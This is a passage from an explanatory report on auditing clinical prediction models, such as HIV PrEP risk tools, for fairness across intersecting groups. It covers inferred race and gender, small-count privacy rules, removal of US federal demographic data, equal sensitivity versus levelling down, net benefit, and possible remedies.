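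An algorithm that infers these attributes creates the same danger, even if nobody asks the patient about them. Tomasev and colleagues discuss a 2017 attempt at Stanford to guess sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics have found serious flaws in it, but Tomasev and colleagues think accurate versions using people's online behaviour are plausible. They still see a role in fairness work for proxies, and for methods that protect every plausible grouping without identifying anyone's group. An auditor who uses a proxy therefore has to protect the inferred labels as carefully as real ones.

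Medical researchers already infer gender from records. Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 studies whose algorithms identify transgender patients from diagnosis codes, prescriptions, procedures or words in doctors' notes. Eleven of the studies checked only how many of the patients they identified were really transgender, and so could not say how many they had missed. Two compared their algorithms with what patients had reported about themselves:

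| Setting | Share of transgender patients found | Share of those identified who reported being transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Fenway Health | 87% | 89% |
| Veterans Health Administration | 34% | 48% |

Some of the veterans may have left their identity off the form because they feared stigma, so the second row may understate the algorithm's accuracy. Either way, an algorithm that works at a clinic specialising in gender minorities may work badly elsewhere.

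The patients such an algorithm finds have had gender-related care that a doctor documented, so their records probably contain more information than those of transgender people who avoid doctors. An audit of these patients would therefore overstate how well a prediction model that relies on full records works for transgender patients in general. An algorithm used in HIV clinics in the Bronx was also significantly less accurate for Hispanic people, which would distort any audit that combined gender with ethnicity.

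### Race that is missing, wrong or inferred

Clinics record race more often than gender identity, but the entries are often unreliable. Staff may have guessed, or the form may have offered too few options. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a review that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers from a leading fairness conference. None matched the US census categories. It also cites a study that found small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

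Dropping patients whose race is missing can hide a model's failures. If those patients also have few visits and tests on record, the audit excludes the people the model is most likely to miss. Keeping them as "Other" or "Unknown" shows how the model performs for them, although the result can be hard to use. In the intensive care audit described earlier, the model flagged 97% of deaths among "Other" patients, but nobody knows which communities those patients belong to.

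Auditors can also estimate race from names and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) studies a widely used method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups. An auditor then counts a patient with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black patient.

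An audit can badly understate a gap between groups when the auditor knows only the neighbourhood of each case. Suppose that groups A and B live in two neighbourhoods, and that group A has 80% of the cases in the first and 20% of those in the second.

| | Group A found | Group B found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 36 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 41 of 50 |
| Second neighbourhood | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 29 of 50 |
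| Both | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 70 of 100 |

The estimated sensitivity for group A is

(0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 29)/(0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50) = 38.6/50 = 77%

The same calculation gives 63% for group B, so the estimated gap is 14 points when the true gap is 40. But the auditor would have identical data if sensitivity depended only on the neighbourhood, at 82% for everyone in the first and 58% for everyone in the second, and the estimates would then be exactly right.

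Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for the error. For the false negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity, the error in a large sample is

[F(1 − Fₐ) × ε − Fₐ(1 − F) × ε′]/s

Here F is the overall false negative rate, Fₐ is the group's estimated false negative rate, and s is the group's true share of all cases. ε and ε′ are the average errors in the group probabilities among missed cases and found cases. In the example, the method assigns 38% of missed cases to group A (the true share is 17%) and 55% of found cases (the true share is 64%). With F = 0.3, Fₐ = 0.228 and s = 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.128, which matches the difference between the estimated false negative rate of 22.8% and the true rate of 10%.

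An auditor without the true labels can't calculate ε or ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting how much the result changes. They did this for a model that predicts osteoporosis, using 100,000 records from women on Medicare. Some differences in false positive rates between four racial groups persisted even with large errors in the probabilities, provided those errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and that the probabilities were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

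BISG separates White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people from everyone else with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95. The AUC is 0.77 for multiracial people and only 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Inferred race is therefore least reliable for the groups that also tend to have the fewest cases in an intersectional audit.

### Counts too small to publish

Privacy rules can stop an auditor from publishing results for small groups. Albert and Delano mention a table of patients flagged by one HIV risk tool that includes a single "transgender female". Someone who knew the clinic's patients might be able to identify her. To prevent this, Medicare's data rules bar researchers from publishing any count from 1 to 10, or a percentage that would reveal one. All of Us, an American research programme, extends that range to 20.

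These rules can have odd effects. Under the Medicare rule, the Kaiser team could have published that its model found 0 of 14 women, because zero is exempt. If the model had found 3, the team would have had to withhold both that number and the 11 it missed, since a reader could subtract 11 from 14. In the intensive care audit with 30 combined groups, the median group had five deaths, so the rule would have hidden at least half the table.

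The limits apply to publication, so a hospital's own auditors can still examine every group. Pooling data from several hospitals may raise a group's count above the limit. If it doesn't, the auditor can publish a result for a larger group and list the smaller groups whose figures are withheld, so that readers don't assume the model passed the audit for those groups.

### What US agencies have stopped collecting

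On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government no longer recognises transgender, nonbinary and intersex people. Over the following year, 360 federal data collections dropped at least one question about sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026). The Williams Institute's *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity* puts the number that dropped gender identity questions at 338. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) reports that nearly half of the deletions were at the Department of Health and Human Services. At least 60 data collections removed questions about sexual orientation, which the order did not cover.

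Certified health record systems would have had to include fields for sexual orientation and gender identity by January 2026. The department decided not to enforce this requirement, although doctors may still collect the information, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation*. In June 2025, ASTP/ONC's *USCDI Version 3.1*, the federal standard for exchanging health records, removed or revised the items on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. A proposed rule would also stop requiring certified systems to have fields for pronouns and for the sex relevant to a particular treatment or test, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

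A hospital can therefore still audit its models by gender identity. The immediate loss is limited because so few records had the field filled in, but the loss will be greater in the longer term. Any one hospital has few transgender patients, so an audit needs many hospitals that record gender identity in the same way, and the federal standard was the obvious means of getting them to do so. Auditors also lose national surveys that they could use to check whether a hospital's transgender patients are typical. Inferring gender will also become harder, because the Veterans Health Administration is phasing out medical treatment for gender dysphoria, and Gronsbell and colleagues expect the diagnosis codes that several algorithms depend on to disappear from its records.

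Other attributes may follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that federal agencies have begun removing questions about race and ethnicity. Taylor (2026), in *CDC plan to cut disability questions from health survey draws pushback*, reports a similar plan for disability questions in a national health survey. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed restricting the census's demographic questions, on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind" and that fewer questions would make it more accurate and efficient (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports that the race question was still under threat in November. Without new census data on race, BISG would have to rely on increasingly outdated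 figures for surnames and neighbourhoods.

### What Crenshaw's argument adds to a table

Complete data on every combination of attributes would still capture only part of what Crenshaw meant by intersectionality. Her 1989 article is about how institutions treat people. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it dismissed staff in reverse order of hiring during a later recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. A table of dismissals by race and sex would have shown that outcome, but not that a seemingly neutral seniority rule had continued the effects of the earlier exclusion, or that the court that heard the women's complaint had no category for it.

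Another case in the article, against Hughes Helicopters, involved a problem with small groups that auditors also face. The court would not let a Black woman represent female employees in general, so she had to prove discrimination using figures on Black women alone, and there were too few of them for the figures to convince the court.

In HIV prevention, a table of sensitivity by group can show that a model identifies no women at risk. To learn why, an auditor has to examine women's care before and after the model scores them. Official criteria made a woman's eligibility for PrEP depend on what she knew about her partner, and doctors often did not ask patients about their sexual history at all. Changing the model's threshold would fix neither problem, but the table is still worth making because it alerts auditors that they need to investigate.

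### The dilemma of small groups

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly groups multiply. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 8 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, even without age. If the roughly 38,000 Americans diagnosed with HIV in 2022 were spread evenly across these groups, each would have about 15 cases.

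A fairness measure that uses every group's result without adjustment is meaningless for groups with only one or two cases. But if the measure makes allowances for small groups, a model can fail those groups and still pass. Merging small groups raises a similar moral problem, because it can hide a failure in one of them.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for a measure of intersectional fairness. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for some groups, especially those that already face discrimination. "Consistent conceptualization" means the measure must apply one idea of fairness, such as equality, without exceptions. "Incentive compatibility" means the measure must not reward people for collecting less data or making predictions they know are wrong.

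The method of Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, does badly on these tests. If the largest weighted gap allowed is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection. The method can also penalise data collection. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If we treat the overall figure as fixed, recruiting more people from the group until it is 20% of the data raises the weighted gap to 0.14, and the same model fails. Molina and Loiseau's proposal tolerates severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people, so it does not apply equality consistently.

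Himmelreich and colleagues propose two measures of whether a model performs well enough in every group, rather than equally well across groups. The "optimist" measure is the lowest upper confidence limit among the groups. An auditor who uses it assumes that the model reaches some minimum level in every group until the data show otherwise. The "pessimist" measure is the lowest lower confidence limit. An auditor who uses it assumes that the model falls short in at least one group until the data show that every group is above the minimum.

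Both measures apply the same minimum to every group, but their simple formula for confidence limits is unreliable in tiny groups. This textbook formula gave an interval of 0% to 0% for the 14 women in the Kaiser data. If a group has one case and the model finds it, the formula puts the pessimist's limit at 100%, while a Wilson interval at the same confidence level puts it at 27%. For the Kaiser women, the Wilson limits would be 16% for the optimist and 0% for the pessimist.

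The results on incentives are mixed. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist can reward a developer for not looking for failures, since a failure counts only if there is enough data to prove it. To test this, they trained models on increasing amounts of data from widely used fairness datasets. Both measures tended to rise, but the models were also improving as they got more training data. A hospital testing a finished model it had bought would get no such improvement, so it would still have an incentive not to look for failures.

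Removing the worst group from the list is also a simpler way to game both measures. Each measure depends on that group, so removing it can raise the score but never lower it. The pessimistic approach gives developers a reason to collect more data about the listed groups, but someone still has to decide which groups to list.

### Five ways to choose the groups

Auditors mostly choose groups protected by discrimination law. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published from 2020 to 2024, 90% of which used demographic groups. Sex appeared in 67% of the studies, race or ethnicity in 64%, age in 36%, socioeconomic groups in 19% and clinical groups in 14%. No study used disability, although many laws prohibit disability discrimination, so the availability of data probably affects which groups auditors choose as much as the law does.

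| Rule for choosing groups | Examples for an HIV model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Women, Black patients | Patients with few visits on record |
| Clinical relevance | MSM, pregnant women | Gaps that come from how doctors treat people |
| Evidence of disadvantage | Black patients, transgender patients | Groups that nobody has counted |
| Data-driven search | Any recorded combination | Attributes that are not on record |
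| Patients' own say | Women unsure of a partner's risk | Failures that patients cannot see |

Legal categories make an audit hard to evade and easy to compare with others, but they differ between countries. Caste, for example, matters in South Asia but is absent from most American lists. An audit that uses only legal categories can also miss patients for whom a model works poorly. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a breast cancer screening system that performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse in some groups defined by the appearance of the scan or the type of tumour.

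Choosing groups by clinical relevance would catch that failure, because it starts from how the disease or the test differs between patients. But it depends on what doctors already know and may overlook differences that medical practice itself creates. Evidence of disadvantage helps to identify those differences. In both health systems that Krakower and colleagues studied, patients with new HIV diagnoses were disproportionately Black, while those whom doctors had prescribed PrEP were disproportionately White. That is a strong reason to check whether a model identifies Black patients at risk of HIV, whatever the law requires.

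Evidence that a group is disadvantaged often depends on population figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease in 2023. The death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans, but calculating that requires the size of each population. If agencies stop counting a group, its disadvantage becomes harder to demonstrate, and an auditor who selects groups by evidence of disadvantage will leave it out.

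A computer search can find groups that nobody thought of, but it also finds chance patterns and is limited to recorded attributes. Patients and staff can name groups that are missing from the data. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care and collected 11 suggestions. One was young Black athletes, whose healthy heart tracings can resemble those of people with a dangerous heart condition. Another was patients with limited English, who might return to hospital because they could not follow their discharge instructions. None of the 73 published studies had examined language.

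Most of these suggestions are hypotheses, since the interviews did not measure how the tools performed. Interviews can also miss unfairness. One clinician couldn't think of any way a tool for reducing blood tests might be unfair to racial minorities, but that is weak evidence that the tool was fair. A patient whom a model never flags usually doesn't know that it could have flagged them.

The rules work best at different stages of an audit. Law, medical knowledge and evidence of disadvantage can supply a short list before anyone sees the results. For an HIV model, that list might be women, MSM and other men, each divided into Black patients and everyone else, plus transgender patients where the records allow. Interviews and computer searches can then suggest additions to test on new patients. The short list alone has six groups, not counting transgender patients. Estimating a sensitivity near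 50% to within 10 points in each group would take nearly 600 cases in total, seven times as many as the Kaiser validation had.

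## Is equal sensitivity the right goal?

When an auditor finds a gap in sensitivity between groups, someone has to decide whether to try to close it. The criterion called equal opportunity requires sensitivity to be the same in every group. The moral case for it is simple, but pursuing it can lead to decisions that help nobody.

### The claim of people who will fall ill

One argument for equal sensitivity is that everyone who will fall ill has an equal claim to be identified. A woman who will acquire HIV next year has as much to gain from PrEP as a man who will. If a model identifies half of such men and no such women, then on this view the rarity of HIV among women does not justify the difference, because the women it misses are among those who will acquire it.

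Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring equal sensitivity gives clinics an incentive to collect better data. When a model predicts badly for women, the burden normally falls on the women it misses. A clinic that has to find the same share of cases in both sexes must flag many more healthy women, so the burden of bad predictions shifts to the clinic. Better data never conflict with this requirement, since a perfect model has a sensitivity of 100% in every group.

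Clinic staff can see patients' estimated risks but not who will become a case. With a shared threshold, they make the same decision for a man and a woman with the same estimated risk. Equal sensitivity instead means that men and women who will become cases have the same chance of being flagged. A clinic usually can't do both, and much of the debate about equal sensitivity is over which matters more.

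### What the algebra rules out

The best-known proofs that fairness criteria conflict grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White ones.

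The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a share p of a group of n people are cases, and the model has sensitivity s and false positive rate f. It flags s × p × n cases and f × (1 − p) × n non-cases. The ratio of false alarms to cases found is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two equal gives

f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, a model might find 85% of the cases in each sex, with a PPV of one in seven for both. If the base rate is 1.6% for men and 0.4% for women, the model's false positive rate is 8.3% for men and 2.0% for women.

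Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. In a calibrated model, the scores in each group add up to the number of cases. Let y be the average score among cases and x the average among non-cases. Then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

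These results apply to requirements on cases and non-cases together. Equal opportunity constrains only the cases, so the results don't rule out equal sensitivity, although people sometimes cite them as proof that it is impossible. In the invented population of 100,000 men and 100,000 women, a clinic could equalise sensitivity with a threshold of 0.5% for men and 0.1% for women, which would flag the 2,000 people at higher risk in each sex. The scores would still be perfectly calibrated, and the false positive rates would be almost equal, at about 2%.

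To equalize sensitivity, the clinic would have to use different thresholds for men and women and accept unequal PPV (1% for men and 0.2% for women). In a real population, some men with a risk of 0.3% would then not be flagged, while women with a risk of 0.2% would be.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a set of flags is consistent with a calibrated score and a common threshold t only if, in every group, the proportion of cases is at least t among flagged people and below t among the rest. The 2,000 flagged women don't meet the first requirement, because only 0.2% of them are cases and the threshold is 0.5%. To meet it and still find the same four expected cases, the clinic could flag at most 800 women. A model with better predictors might identify those 800, so the conflict in this example comes from weak predictors as well as unequal base rates.

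### Equality by finding fewer cases

A developer can also close a sensitivity gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They imagine a lung cancer tool that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developers begin by flagging more Black patients, which finds more cancers and causes more needless scans. Eventually they decide that they can't accept any more false alarms. A gap remains, and the only way left to close it is to stop flagging some White patients. With 100 cases in each group, the results might look like this:

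| | White cases found | Black cases found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 | 20 points |
| After flagging more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
| After also flagging fewer White patients | 70 | 70 | None |

The last step leaves ten more White patients with an undetected cancer and helps no Black patient, yet it would count as an improvement in an audit that reported only the gap in sensitivity.

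Standard fairness software tends to equalise sensitivity by raising it in one group and lowering it in the other. The software searches for the most accurate model that meets the equality constraint, and changing decisions about the patients whom the model is least sure of reduces accuracy only slightly. Both groups have such patients, so the software changes decisions in both. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, with a constraint of equal sensitivity, sensitivity rose for women and fell for men. An example from IBM's toolkit showed similar behaviour. Neither example used medical data. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average sensitivity in every group.

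Requiring calibration makes the problem worse. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that a calibrated model can satisfy one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates (defined from the average score among cases). But when developers have already done their best for the worse-served group, no method does better than replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-served group with that group's average.

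In the population of 200,000, the average score among cases is 0.51% for men and 0.10% for women. To equalise those averages, the clinic would have to give 87% of men, chosen at random, the average male risk of 0.04% instead of their own scores. At a threshold of 0.5%, men's sensitivity would fall from 50.5% to about 7%, and women's would remain zero. Pleiss and colleagues find their own solution unsatisfactory, especially in health care, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

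Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the goal of equal sensitivity with a minimum for every group. For example, a health system could require a sensitivity of at least 70%. The second row of the lung cancer table would meet this requirement, and developers would gain nothing by finding fewer cases among White patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues still regard a gap as a useful warning that a model may be harming one group, but they object to using it to choose between models.

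The moral argument for equal sensitivity also supports a minimum sensitivity for every group better than it supports equality. A woman whom the model misses can object to being missed, and missing more men could make sensitivity equal without addressing her objection.

Finding more cases in one group sometimes means finding fewer in another. Suppose the clinic can contact only 2,000 people. If it contacts the 2,000 higher-risk men, it can expect to find 20 cases. If it instead contacts 1,000 of those men and 1,000 of the higher-risk women, sensitivity is 25% in both sexes, but it can expect to find only 12 cases, eight fewer. Requiring a minimum sensitivity for each group would not avoid this trade-off.

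### Counting false alarms

A model could meet any minimum sensitivity by flagging everyone, so false alarms have to count too. Net benefit per person is

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of cases flagged, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people. It is a poor measure for comparing groups, however. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more damage where the disease is common.

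Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that takes each group's starting point into account:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × NB

Here λ is the proportion of cases that treatment prevents. Without treatment, the result is the share of the group who stay healthy. A group in which nobody would have the disease scores 1.

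They tried the measure on two models built from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first predicted type 2 diabetes within five years in 477,558 people, so that doctors could refer those with a risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme. They set λ at 0.58, based on a trial of such a programme. These are the results per 10,000 people, for a model that included ethnicity as a predictor:

| Ethnicity | Nobody referred | Model used | Gain |
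|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gain of 55 means the model did as much good as preventing 55 cases per 10,000 Asian people with no false alarms. The groups with the most diabetes gained the most, so the difference between White and Asian people shrank by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). The model reduced health inequality, whether or not its sensitivity was equal across groups.

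The second model selected people for lung cancer scans at a threshold of 1.5%, with a λ of 0.20. The most deprived fifth of the population gained 5.0 per 10,000 and the next fifth 2.1. The team also limited scans to 3% of people, though the model would have flagged nearly 5%, and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else. Among the efficient choices, the benefit varied by 4.2 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth but by only 0.8 for the whole population. Favouring the most deprived patients therefore reduced the overall benefit only slightly, unlike dividing 2,000 contacts between men and women in the HIV example.

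Even the gap in net benefit between two groups can narrow without helping either group. Referring a random 5% of people to the diabetes programme narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 25 per 10,000, but left both groups worse off than referring nobody. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend raising the net benefit of the worst-off group.

In the invented HIV population, equal sensitivity would leave women worse off, by the clinic's own values, than flagging no women at all. At a threshold of 0.5%, each false alarm counts as 1/199 of a case found. Flagging the 2,000 higher-risk men finds 20 expected cases and produces 1,980 false alarms, for a net benefit of 20 − 1,980/199, or +10.05 per 100,000 men. Flagging the 2,000 higher-risk women finds 4 expected cases and produces 1,996 false alarms, for a net benefit of 4 − 1,996/199, or −6.03 per 100,000 women.

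Women start with a higher subgroup net benefit than men because only about 8 in 100,000 women will acquire HIV, compared with 40 in 100,000 men. A policy of helping the worst-off group would therefore favour men. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce differences in health between the sexes, but it does nothing for the individual women who will acquire HIV, whose claim was the reason for wanting equal sensitivity.

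### How bad is an unnecessary conversation?

The negative result for women depends on the threshold of 0.5%, which reflects someone's judgement about the harm of a false alarm. This table shows how the net benefit of flagging the same people changes with that judgement:

| Threshold | False alarms accepted per case found | Net benefit per 100,000 men | Net benefit per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
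| 0.5% | 199 | +10.05 | −6.03 |
| 0.2% | 499 | +16.03 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | +18.02 | +2.00 |

Flagging the women does neither good nor harm on balance at a threshold of 0.2%, the lower of the Kaiser Permanente team's two cut-offs, and does more good than harm at 0.1%. At either threshold, the clinic could also use the same cut-off for both sexes and reach equal sensitivity while treating men and women at the same risk alike.

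There is a good argument that 0.5% is too high a threshold for starting a conversation about PrEP. A woman who has no reason to take the drug can say so. Many people would think these conversations worthwhile even if each took ten minutes and only one in a thousand prevented a lifelong infection.

On the other hand, some patients may find the subject stigmatising. Doctors who get too many alerts may also start ignoring them, as may have happened in Dallas. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest calculating results for a range of thresholds, which is sensible when the harm is this uncertain.

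Better predictors would change the result without any change in value judgments. If a model could find the same four expected female cases by flagging 400 women instead of 2,000, net benefit at a threshold of 0.5% would be 4 − 396/199, or +2.01 per 100,000. The women-specific HIV models suggest that records contain some useful signals that the 2019 models missed.

Adding up net benefit across groups also assumes that finding a case is worth the same in each group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, illustrate the problem with SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk. They compared giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment with using the model to choose whom to treat, at a threshold of 3%. The model's net benefit was lower by 1.60 per 1,000 men and higher by 3.45 per 1,000 women,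 so the average favoured the model.

However, trials suggest that the treatment prevents 28% of events in men and 15% in women. Multiplying by those figures gives a loss of 1.60 × 0.28 = 0.45 for men and a gain of 3.45 × 0.15 = 0.52 for women, so using the model is still slightly better than treating everyone. If the treatment prevented only 12% of events in women, their gain would be 0.41 and treating everyone would be better. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the point, and think the model's poor result in men may come from poor calibration, which recalibration could fix. They also show that subgroup net benefit has the same weakness if the harm of leaving the disease untreated differs between groups.

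In the HIV example, a clinic might value finding a female case more highly than a male case, perhaps because preventing a woman's infection could also protect a future child. If the clinic thought false alarms were no more harmful for women than for men, it should set a lower threshold for women. Valuing female cases 2.5 times as highly would lower the women's threshold from 0.5% to 0.2%.

### Ranking across groups

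An AUC calculated within each group can't reveal the women's problem in this example, because it is 0.74 for both sexes. The women's AUC compares female cases only with healthy women, but under a shared threshold, how their scores compare with men's also matters. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a group-level AUC to address this. It is the probability that a case scores higher than a non-case when at least one of the two belongs to the group.

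They applied it to PREVENT, the American cardiovascular risk equations, using records of 166,088 patients, 2,934 of whom had an event. They also calculated a group-level version of the concordance index, a related measure of whether people who have an event sooner get higher scores.

| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
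| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

Groups that look alike on the within-group measures differ on the group-level ones, but the group-level results conflict. PREVENT appears to perform unusually badly for Asian and Hispanic patients on the group-level AUC, but unusually well on the group-level concordance index. For patients with public insurance, the pattern is reversed. Differences in length of follow-up might be responsible, because the concordance index uses only pairs in which one person had an event while the other was still under observation. Until someone explains the conflict, neither result is good evidence about whether PREVENT is fair.

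The group-level AUC can also be falsely reassuring. In the invented HIV population, it is 0.88 for women and 0.83 for men, although a shared threshold of 0.5% finds none of the female cases. The women's figure is high because most of the pairs consist of a male case and a healthy woman, and the model ranks 99% of those correctly. It ranks only 50% correctly when a female case is paired with a healthy man. An auditor who wants to know whether a shared threshold disadvantages women should report that last comparison separately. Wang, Hong and colleagues advise against relying on their measures alone, especially for small groups.

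### What each remedy changes

Changing a group's threshold is the most direct way to change its sensitivity. The scores stay the same, so calibration and the ranking within the group do too. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the scores are as accurate as the data allow, adjusting thresholds gives the best possible equal-opportunity decisions, and retraining the model is then unnecessary.

An earlier medical study by Pfohl and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it found that building fairness into training typically improved neither performance nor net benefit, and it favoured adjusting thresholds instead. The small gains from intersectional debiasing in emergency departments are a partial exception. Choosing a threshold for a group still requires many cases, so a threshold based on 14 women would be very unreliable.

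Training a separate model for each group sounds fairer, but the evidence for it is weak. Markus (2025), in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, tested the idea for OHDSI, an international network for research on health records. The study used Dutch primary care records to predict hospital readmission within 30 days in 44,938 patients and dementia within five years in 30,985. Here are the AUCs for dementia:

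| Method | Women, joint model | Women, separate model | Men, joint model | Men, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.814 |

The separate models were no better at ranking patients, probably because each was trained on only about half the data. They also had larger differences between the sexes in sensitivity and false positive rate, especially for dementia. This second finding is less certain because the dementia test set had only about 90 cases of each sex, so chance alone could easily produce a sensitivity gap of 10 points. But nothing in the results suggests that separate models were fairer.

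Adding group membership as a predictor can help or harm a group. In the diabetes study, leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate risk for Asian people and reduced their benefit by 32 per 10,000 (95% interval 16 to 49). In the HIV example, adding sex corrected everyone's predicted risk but cut women's sensitivity to zero.

Including age and sex in a model can also harm people in a combined group while helping on average. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with four groups of about 25 people each. All the young men and older women have a condition, and none of the young women or older men do. A model without age and sex flags no one and makes 50 errors. A simple model that adds one adjustment for age and another for sex can't represent this pattern, and it makes the fewest errors by flagging everyone except the older men.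 That reduces the number of errors to 24, but all of them affect young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

The same team looked for such harm in six clinical datasets. With the usual kind of regression, four of the datasets had at least one group whose error rate would have been significantly lower if the model had ignored their attributes or they had reported someone else's. A few of these results may be due to chance, because the team used a lenient 10% significance level and tested several groups per dataset. The team measured overall errors, not sensitivity. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend comparing models with and without the attributes, then using whichever works best for each group. Developers should make that choice on separate data.

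| Remedy | Sensitivity gap | Calibration within groups | Ranking within groups | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for the group with more missed cases | Shrinks | No change | No change | Rises only if the old threshold was too high |
| Withholding information about the better-served group | Shrinks | No change | Worse for that group | Falls |
| Separate models | Can go either way | Can suffer if cases are few | Little change or slightly worse | Little change in the diabetes and lung cancer studies |
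| Group membership as a predictor | Can go either way | Usually improves | Usually little change | Usually rises overall, but can fall for some groups |
| Better predictors for the group with more missed cases | Usually shrinks | No change if the model is refitted well | Improves | Rises |

For women at risk of HIV, a clinic could lower the threshold now if its doctors and patients think the extra conversations are worth having. Better predictors would reduce the number of conversations needed to find each case, but developers would first have to collect information that most records lack, such as a partner's risk.

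## What should a fairness report contain, and what do guidelines and laws require?

A clinic can choose among those remedies only if someone has published the model's results for each group, and developers often don't. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited papers, 23 on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, such as the difference in sensitivity between two groups. The team had expected to find fairness metrics more often in the COVID-19 papers, because the metrics were already well established when the pandemic began.

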